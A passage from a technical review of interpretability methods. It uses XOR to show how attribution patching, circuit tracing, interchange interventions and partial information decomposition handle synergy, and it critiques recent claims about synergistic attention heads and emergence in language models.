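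Kramár and colleagues had already found that gradient-based estimates miss many components because some attention weights are so close to 0 or 1 that their gradient nearly vanishes. They recompute those weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error in the estimates comes from how the whole network after the patched component responds. The error was almost unrelated to the curvature at the component itself (correlation 0.04), and correcting for that curvature alone made the estimates much worse.

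Their method corrects components one at a time and omits the terms that link two components, which would take on the order of n² calculations for n components. They correctly argue that these terms don't affect the ranking of single components, but for XOR the omitted term is the one that reveals the combination.

### Circuit graphs with additive edges

Recent work on *circuit tracing* draws a graph of how a model reached its answer on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, first train a *transcoder*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of the model's MLP layers instead of reconstructing its own input. They then hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values for that prompt. With these fixed, the total input to a feature t is a sum over earlier features s (plus similar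 terms for the input tokens and for reconstruction errors):

h_t = Σ a_s w_{s→t}.

Here a_s is the activation of feature s, and w_{s→t} is the weight of its connection to t. Each product a_s w_{s→t} is an edge in the graph, and t becomes active if h_t exceeds a threshold.

If a and b were the only features with edges to y, fixed weights couldn't produce XOR, for the same reason that no linear classifier can. The weight of a would have to depend on b:

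y = b + (1 − 2b)a.

Each graph can be exactly right for its own prompt, but the weight changes sign with b and averages zero over balanced prompts.

The weights can stay fixed if the transcoder has a feature, "both", that is active only when a and b are both on, because that feature's threshold supplies the nonlinearity. The output is then y = a + b − 2 × both, and each prompt's graph contains a different part of this rule.

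| Active inputs | Edges into y | y |
|---|---|---|
| a | a: +1 | 1 |
| b | b: +1 | 1 |
| a and b | a: +1, b: +1, both: −2 | 0 |

When only a is on, the graph doesn't show that b matters. The edge of −2, which turns the sum into an XOR, exists only when y is off. The graphs leave out inactive features by default, so if y is an internal feature, no default graph will contain that edge. Ameisen and colleagues list inactive features among the limits of their method and suggest comparing prompts where a feature is active with similar prompts where it is not. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to diffusion models, breaks down h_t instead of the final activation, partly because h_t stays informative when the feature is off. The method's sum is exact only while the set of active features stays the same, and switching on b changes that set.

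Another option is to study the weights without any particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these hard to interpret because many reflect interference between unrelated features. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes their remedy, which emphasizes connections between features that are often active together, and criticizes it because the result depends on the dataset. For XOR, filtering by co-occurrence would also remove the edge of −2 between "both" and y, because the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such filters miss connections through which one feature suppresses another.

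A graph computed with fixed attention patterns can miss a combination completely. Suppose one earlier position stores a, another stores its opposite, and b determines which of the two an attention head reads. The head's output is a XOR b, but the graph has an edge only from the position the head read and none from b. Ameisen and colleagues report that their graphs were "essentially useless" in many cases where the interesting part of the computation was choosing where to attend. In one multiple-choice question, the graph connected the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but not to the knowledge that made B correct. They note that attention scores depend on products of pairs of features, so credit could be assigned to pairs, but the number of pairs grows quadratically. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also fixes the attention patterns.

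The graphs describe a substitute for the model, so the researchers who built them tested whether changing a feature had the same effect on both. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

### Interchange interventions

An *interchange intervention* uses patching to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher picks one of the algorithm's internal variables and proposes where the network stores it. They then copy the activations there from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. If the proposal is right, the network should give the answer the algorithm gives on the base input when that variable is set to the value it has on the source input. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of tests in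 which the network gives this answer.

Suppose a network computes the parity of three bits, a, b and c, and a researcher suspects that it first computes v = a XOR b and then y = v XOR c. For the base input (0, 0, 1), the answer is 1.

| Source input | v in the source | Predicted answer | Answer if the place stores only a |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
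| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A place that stores v passes every test, while a place that stores only a passes half of them, which is no better than chance. In the last row, both bits differ between the two runs and the answer should not change. An unchanged answer was a false negative in ordinary patching, but here it is evidence for v.

A layer can pass all these tests before the network has computed v. One of the two-unit networks described earlier computes XOR using only the sum a + b. If the parity network computes v this way, copying that sum from the source run passes every test, one layer before any unit has computed the XOR. A linear probe for v can detect this, because it scores at most 75% when the layer contains only the separate bits or their sum.

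Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ran interchange interventions on a task of this kind. The input consists of four short vectors, and the answer is 1 if the equality of the first two matches the equality of the last two:

y = (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

This is the complement of the XOR of two internal bits, one for each equality. If half the pairs of each kind are equal, neither bit alone is associated with the answer. Sutter and colleagues trained a three-layer network to more than 99% accuracy and searched each layer for the two bits. With only rotations and reflections of the activations allowed, they could swap the bits well in the early layers but much less well in the third, probably because the network has largely combined the bits by then.

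### Alignments that are too flexible

When Sutter and colleagues allowed nonlinear transformations, interchange accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. It also exceeded 80% in a network with random weights that had never learned the task. They then tested a simple algorithm for IOI in language models. With nonlinear transformations, interchange accuracy reached 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models, and they could also align the algorithm with small Pythia models that never learn IOI.

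XOR makes the reason easy to see. If a layer stores a and b separately, a reversible transformation can rewrite them as

(a, b) → (a XOR b, b).

The researcher copies the first entry from the source run and reverses the transformation. The rest of the network then receives values of a and b whose XOR is the source's v, and this intervention passes every test. The transformation itself computed the XOR, as a probe with two hidden units can.

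Sutter and colleagues prove a general version. Their main assumptions are that, at each layer, every input produces a different activation vector and every possible answer has some activation vector that produces it, and that the network solves the task. The transformation can then identify each input from its activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and output activations that produce that answer. Under these conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network, so a match gives no information about how the network works.

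The theorem shows only that such a transformation exists. The authors describe it as extreme overfitting and don't claim that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. In their experiments, a proposed algorithm that stores the whole first vector stayed near 50% even with nonlinear transformations. They attribute this to the transformations being too inflexible. In practice, a high score therefore means little unless the transformation is limited and the score is compared with that of an untrained network.

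Restricting the search to linear directions helps but doesn't remove the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares learned directions with patches that copy a component's whole state. When the researchers fixed the attention weights, whole-state patches kept 90% of their effect, but the part of a learned direction's effect outside the intended route depended largely on changing those weights. An attention weight of 0.01 becomes large only if the underlying score rises by about log(100), or 4.6. A search that rewards large effects can find a direction that raises the score this much, even if ordinary inputs never would.

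Several explanations can also pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) exhaustively searched one small network trained on XOR and found 59 circuits that reproduce its behaviour, with 114,230 interpretations of what their parts compute. One circuit had 24 valid interpretations. In one interpretation, the circuit computes XOR by combining "not both" and "at least one", and in another it uses additional logical steps.

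## Measuring synergy with information decomposition

Information decomposition measures how the information about an answer is spread over several variables. It needs only a joint distribution, while interventions, which show what a network's output depends on, need a running network and a list of components to change. Interaction information gives only redundancy minus synergy, so in 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed *partial information decomposition* (PID) to measure the two separately.

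### Two sources and a missing equation

For two sources, a and b, PID splits their information about a target y into four parts. Redundancy R is available from either source alone, U_a is available only from a, U_b is available only from b, and synergy S is available only from both together.

I(a; y) = R + U_a

I(b; y) = R + U_b

I(a, b; y) = R + U_a + U_b + S

The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual information, which can be calculated from the joint distribution. But the three equations have four unknowns, so one part must be defined separately, and the other three then follow. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) note in *Shannon invariants* that R − S is the same under every definition because it equals the interaction information.

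XOR seems to need no extra definition. Neither input alone gives any information about the output, so if no part can be negative, R, U_a and U_b are all zero and the whole bit is synergy. AND is less clear because each input alone gives 0.311 bits and both together give 0.811, which fits any redundancy from 0 to 0.311 bits, with a corresponding synergy from 0.189 to 0.5 bits.

Williams and Beer's definition starts with how informative a source is about one particular answer v:

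I(y = v; a) = Σ p(a | v) log₂ [p(v | a) / p(v)].

Redundancy is the smaller of the two sources' values, averaged over the answers:

R = Σ p(v) min{I(y = v; a), I(y = v; b)}.

For AND, if the answer is 1, then a must be 1, which raises the probability of that answer from 1/4 to 1/2 and counts as 1 bit. If the answer is 0, a is 0 two thirds of the time, which raises the probability of that answer from 3/4 to 1. Otherwise a is 1, which lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2. The weighted average of the information in these two cases is 0.082 bits. The values for b are the same, so R = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.082 = 0.311 bits. Neither input has unique information, and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy.

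Many later studies use a shortcut, the *minimum-mutual-information rule*, which sets R to the smaller of I(a; y) and I(b; y). It gives the same result for AND.

### The copied pair

Both definitions give a counterintuitive result when the target is the pair (a, b), where a and b are independent fair bits. Each source provides 1 bit of information about the pair, its own value, and together they provide 2. One would expect each source's bit to be unique information, with no redundancy or synergy. But both definitions give 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information, and 1 bit of synergy, because they take the smaller of the two amounts, here 1 bit each, regardless of whether the sources provide the same information.

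*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, March 2026) reviews how this example shaped the field. Researchers kept Williams and Beer's framework but rejected their measure and proposed replacements. The review counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus on which is best.

One well-known replacement, BROJA, holds fixed the joint distribution of each source with the target, then finds the overall joint distribution in which the sources together provide the least information about the target (Kolchinsky, 2026, *Redundancy and Synergy in Multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell Order*). Synergy is the information the actual sources provide beyond that minimum. Another replacement, based on *shared exclusions*, measures redundancy by what one learns about the target from a statement such as "a is 0 or b is 0". The table gives redundancy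 and then synergy, in bits, for four targets computed from two fair bits.

| Target | Joint information | Original measure or minimum rule | BROJA | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a XOR b | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | −0.58 and 0.42 |
| a AND b | 0.81 | 0.31 and 0.50 | 0.31 and 0.50 | 0.12 and 0.31 |
| a + b | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 | −0.08 and 0.42 |
| the pair (a, b) | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.42 and 0.42 |

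The measures give different results even for XOR. If both bits are 0, the statement "a is 0 or b is 0" leaves three possible rows of the truth table, and y has its true value of 0 in only one of them. The statement therefore lowers the probability of y's true value from 1/2 to 1/3, which makes the redundancy negative under some measures. According to the review, supporters of these measures interpret negative parts as misinformation.

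### Properties that cannot all hold

Better definitions won't settle the matter completely, because some of the properties that researchers want are incompatible. XOR gives an example. Take three sources, a, b and c = a XOR b, and let the target be all three together. Any two of them determine the third, so the target is also a copy of any two sources under different labels. Now suppose that a measure

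- gives no redundancy to two independent sources when the target is a copy of them,
- doesn't depend on how anyone labels the target's values, and
- never produces a negative part.

Then no two of the three sources share any information, and their separate bits must add up to at least 3. But the target contains only 2 bits, so no measure within Williams and Beer's framework can have all three properties.

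Kolchinsky avoids the contradiction by changing the framework. He defines redundancy as the most information one could have about the target without outperforming any single source at any decision. He defines the combined information of the separate sources independently, and doesn't require the two quantities to be related like the overlap and union of sets. As a result, the three equations no longer all hold.

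He also finds the minimum rule sound for a one-dimensional Gaussian target with two Gaussian sources, where a broad class of redundancy measures reduces to it. The result doesn't extend to targets with several dimensions, because different sources can then carry information about different dimensions. In his test case, each of two sources observes one of two independent features with noise, and the minimum rule gives half a bit of redundancy where there should be none.

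### What a synergy figure does not mean

A system can show synergy even if it only adds its inputs, as in the third row of the table. The sum a + b is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Knowing a leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so a alone gives 0.5 bits, as does b. Together they give 1.5 bits, which is 0.5 more than the total of the two separate amounts. Synergy equals this difference plus the redundancy, so it is at least 0.5 bits under any measure that doesn't allow negative redundancy.

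Yet a and b don't interact in this function. Switching a on raises y by 1 whatever b is, and the function's expansion contains no product of a and b. The third-order connected information is zero. Synergy arises because b obscures the contribution of a, so someone who sees only a = 1 can't tell whether y is 1 or 2. All the measures in the table give the sum exactly as much synergy as XOR.

Even a positive synergy under a popular rule may reflect no joint information. In the fourth row, the minimum rule assigns 1 bit of synergy to two unrelated bits that each give their own value.

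We also can't tell from synergy how the dependence came about. Like any other statistic of the joint distribution, synergy has the same value for the encrypted message and the staircase lamp discussed earlier.

### More than two sources

With three sources a, b and c, the same information can be available from c alone and also from a and b together, and PID needs a separate term for each such arrangement. There are 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. Ordinary mutual information supplies only 2ⁿ − 1 equations for n sources, or 31 for five, so the decomposition depends almost entirely on how redundancy is defined.

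Researchers therefore usually calculate a summary. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information*, introduced the *O-information*, which is the difference between two measures of total dependence:

Ω = [Σ H(xᵢ) − H(all)] − [H(all) − Σ H(xᵢ | the rest)].

The first bracket is the multi-information. The second is the part of the joint entropy that isn't private to any single variable. Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates. For three variables, Ω equals the interaction information.

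The size of Ω does not measure synergy in bits. For example, ten independent fair bits and their parity have a multi-information of 1 bit, and the second bracket is 10 bits, so Ω = 1 − 10 = −9 bits. For eleven copies of a single fair bit, Ω is +9 bits.

Gutknecht and colleagues propose two averages that don't depend on any definition of redundancy. One is the average number of sources that could each supply the information alone, and the other is the average number whose loss would remove it:

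r̄ = Σ I(xᵢ; y) / I(all; y)

v̄ = Σ I(xᵢ; y | the rest) / I(all; y).

For the parity of n fair bits, r̄ is 0 and v̄ is n, so together they correctly indicate a combination of n bits. For the copied pair, both averages are 1, which is sensible but would also fit a target that is half redundant and half synergistic. The formulas need only a few terms, but with many sources, estimates of I(all; y) still have the bias described earlier.

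Another common shortcut is to decompose small groups of variables and average the results. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, explain why this gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the synergy in a whole layer. Pairs can show too little synergy because no pair of bits carries information about a three-bit parity. They can also show too much, because a pair leaves out what other neurons store. If the answer is a XOR b, two neurons that store a and b look purely synergistic, even when a third neuron stores a XOR b directly.

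### Representational complexity and the trend across layers

Ehrlich and colleagues wanted to know how many neurons one has to observe together, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the correct label. For each PID term, they take the smallest number of neurons that provides it, m. Their *representational complexity* is the average of m, weighted by the size of each term:

C = Σ (size of term × m) / I(all; y).

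C is 1 if single neurons provide all the information, as in a layer with one neuron for each label. It equals the number of neurons if no information is available without all of them. C is 1.89 for the XOR of two neurons with eight activation levels each, divided into high and low, and 2.83 for the corresponding three-neuron parity.

These values fall short of 2 and 3 because Ehrlich and colleagues use shared exclusions. The shortfall is much larger for simpler neurons. For the XOR of two plain bits, the synergy of 0.42 in the table gives C = 1.42. Sixteen labels stored as a four-bit binary code score higher, at 1.67, even though each neuron alone supplies a different bit of the label. This higher score comes from the measure's treatment of copied bits, and a measure that gave them no synergy would score the code at 1. Ehrlich and colleagues instead interpret the score as a sign that an efficient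 code forces some information into combinations.

To apply the measure to real networks, they trained classifiers whose activations could take only four or eight values. With continuous activations, nearly every input produces a unique vector, so the mutual information is infinite or equals the entropy of the labels. One network classified handwritten digits and had three successive layers of five neurons each, the largest size for which a full decomposition is practical. Across 20 training runs, C fell during training and was lower in later layers. In a larger network for classifying photographs, C followed the same pattern in the last small layers, after a plateau early in training.

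In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) used O-information and found what looks like the opposite trend. Redundancy dominates the first layer of a classifier, and synergy dominates the last. They suggest that early neurons share general features such as edges, while late neurons represent class-specific concepts.

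The two findings can both be correct, because the measures can give different results for the same layer. For example, a layer might have ten neurons, one for each digit, with exactly one active at a time. Single neurons provide all the information about the digit, so C = 1. But if the digits are equally common, the O-information among the neurons is −1.95 bits (synergy-dominated), since any nine neurons determine the tenth. Adding the label as an eleventh variable changes it to +1.37 bits (redundancy-dominated). Calling late layers synergistic therefore means little without knowing which variables the measure includes.

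Even measures with the same purpose can give different results. Ehrlich and colleagues also tried an alternative to C that uses only conditional entropies. In the digit network, this alternative fell only early in training and didn't decrease from layer to layer.

### The synergistic core in language models

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, January 2026) reports that the middle layers of language models process information synergistically, while early and late layers process it mostly redundantly. The paper compares this pattern with the human brain, where earlier work had found more synergy in regions far from sensory input and motor output.

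They gave each model prompts from six categories, from grammar correction to emotional understanding, and let it generate 100 tokens. At every token, they recorded the length (norm) of each attention head's output vector, which gave one series of numbers per head. For every pair of heads, they then decomposed the information that the two current values provide about the two next values. An extension of PID to several targets splits this information into sixteen terms, and they kept two: redundancy that remains redundancy at the next step, and synergy that remains synergy. They averaged these terms over all pairs that included a given head, and used the averages to rank the heads from most redundant to most synergistic.

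Synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle layers of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. The expert modules in DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

They then intervened on the heads. Disabling heads in order of synergy changed the models' output probabilities more than disabling them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on math problems more than adding it to random or redundant ones. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the synergistic half led to higher accuracy than updating a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations across runs) or the redundant half (by about 5). With supervised training, the choice of half made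 no significant difference.

These results are good evidence that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but it is much less certain that those heads matter because they combine information.

Most of the content of a head's output is in its direction, which the norm discards. A head that writes a vector u when a XOR b is 1 and −u when it is 0 has the same norm in both cases, so its series of norms does not reflect the XOR. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification. The analysis of pairs also has the problem that Ehrlich and colleagues described, since it cannot detect combinations of three heads or check whether a third head supplies the same information by itself.

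The definition of redundancy raises a more basic problem. The paper prints Williams and Beer's original formula, but *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes the same analysis as using the minimum rule. Rosas is an author of both papers. With either definition, the target is the next values of both heads, which resembles the copied pair.

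Suppose the norms of two heads are unrelated, and each norm's current value gives c bits about its own next value and none about the other's. The usual form of the minimum rule for several targets sets persistent redundancy to the least information that either current value gives about either next value. That is zero here, because neither norm predicts the other. Solving for the other terms then gives a persistent synergy of 2c bits, which is all the information the pair gives about its next values, while several other terms come out negative. The rule would therefore count two unrelated heads as purely synergistic.

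The ranking may therefore partly measure how little a head's activity resembles that of other heads. This would also explain the ablation results, even if the heads don't combine information, because when researchers disable a head with no duplicate, no other head does the same job. Training could produce the pattern too, by making the middle heads more specialised.

Layer position also complicates the comparison between synergistic and redundant heads, because the most synergistic heads lie mainly in the middle layers and the most redundant ones near the first and last layers. Choosing both kinds of head from the same layer would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of layer position, as would repeating the analysis with a measure that gives unrelated heads no synergy.

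### Decomposing written reasoning

In *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) apply PID to the steps a language model writes before its answer. They aim to detect steps that merely repeat earlier ones. They count a step as repetitive if the information about the final answer that it shares with the preceding text clearly exceeds both its unique information and its synergy with that text.

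A single solution doesn't provide a distribution, so they had GPT-4o mini write up to 50 versions of each problem and its solution with different numbers. A separate small model converted the earlier steps, the current step and the answer into vectors. They sorted each set of vectors into ten groups and used BROJA to decompose the information in the group labels.

On a benchmark with annotated repetitions, the method identified repetitive steps with 61.9% accuracy, compared with 51.6% for a simple measure of text similarity. The number of steps it flagged rose with the length of the reasoning, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 on school mathematics problems. Some of this correlation arises because longer solutions have more steps to flag.

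A sample of 50 examples is small for this purpose. Even if the labels were unrelated and all groups were equally common, the two sets of steps would appear to provide about 2.8 bits of information about the answer. The method also examines only text, so it can't show how the model's activations combine information.

The introductory example from Halder and colleagues repeats the confusion over sums. One step calculates 3x, the next calculates 2y, and the answer is 3x + 2y. They call the information predominantly synergistic because neither step alone determines the answer. That is a reasonable use of the word, but here synergy only means that the answer has two parts.

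### Synergy as a criterion for emergence

AI researchers often say that a capability "emerges", or that a group of AI agents is more than the sum of its parts, without giving a definition that others could test. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They would apply the same criterion to attention heads, groups of agents, and people working with AI.

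The proposal is useful because it requires anyone who claims emergence to name the parts and the outcome, and because it distinguishes ten agents that contribute different things from ten that duplicate each other. It also doesn't depend on how a benchmark awards points, a dependence that has made some earlier claims of emergence look like artefacts of scoring.

One of their tests concerns a quantity V that describes the whole system, such as a group's total error. It compares how well V predicts its own future with how well the parts x₁ to x_n predict it separately:

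Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(xᵢ now; V later).

A positive Ψ is supposed to indicate synergy over time, but Ψ can be positive even when the parts never interact. Suppose someone tosses ten coins and leaves them on a table, and V is the number of heads. V predicts its own future perfectly, which provides 2.71 bits. Each coin alone provides 0.077 bits about V's future, or 0.77 bits summed over all ten, so Ψ = 1.94 bits. This happens because V is a sum. Riedl and Rosas warn about the opposite error, in which redundancy among the parts makes Ψ negative despite real synergy.

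Their main example of a group is an experiment by Riedl in which ten language-model agents each proposed a number. The numbers had to add up to a hidden target, and the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. V was the group's error, which is again a sum. Ψ was significantly above zero. So was the result of a second test, which decomposes the information that two agents' current guesses provide about both of their next guesses. The second test used the minimum rule, so two agents that each follow their own habits could pass it.

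Riedl and Rosas report several checks on these results, including a comparison that allows for each agent's tendency to repeat itself, which may remove some of this effect. They also repeated the analysis with Williams and Beer's original redundancy measure, but that measure treats the copied pair in the same way. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted which groups succeeded, but the combination of the two did.

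They acknowledge that theory doesn't determine the choice of parts, target, timescale or redundancy measure, and recommend checking that a result holds under other choices. In their example of people answering questions with an AI's help, they find synergy but note that "the mechanism generating it here is additive". They don't regard this as an objection, since synergy in their sense describes where information is available, not how it arose.

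Positive synergy is defensible as a necessary condition for emergence, because there is little reason to speak of emergence if every part already provides everything the whole does. But Riedl and Rosas also treat it as sufficient, for example when they write that the criterion "requires only Syn > 0" in the human–AI case. By that standard, a staircase lamp is emergent, because its two switches have 1 bit of synergy about whether it is on. Every network that computes XOR is also emergent, whatever happens inside it, because the synergy between the inputs is a property of the task.
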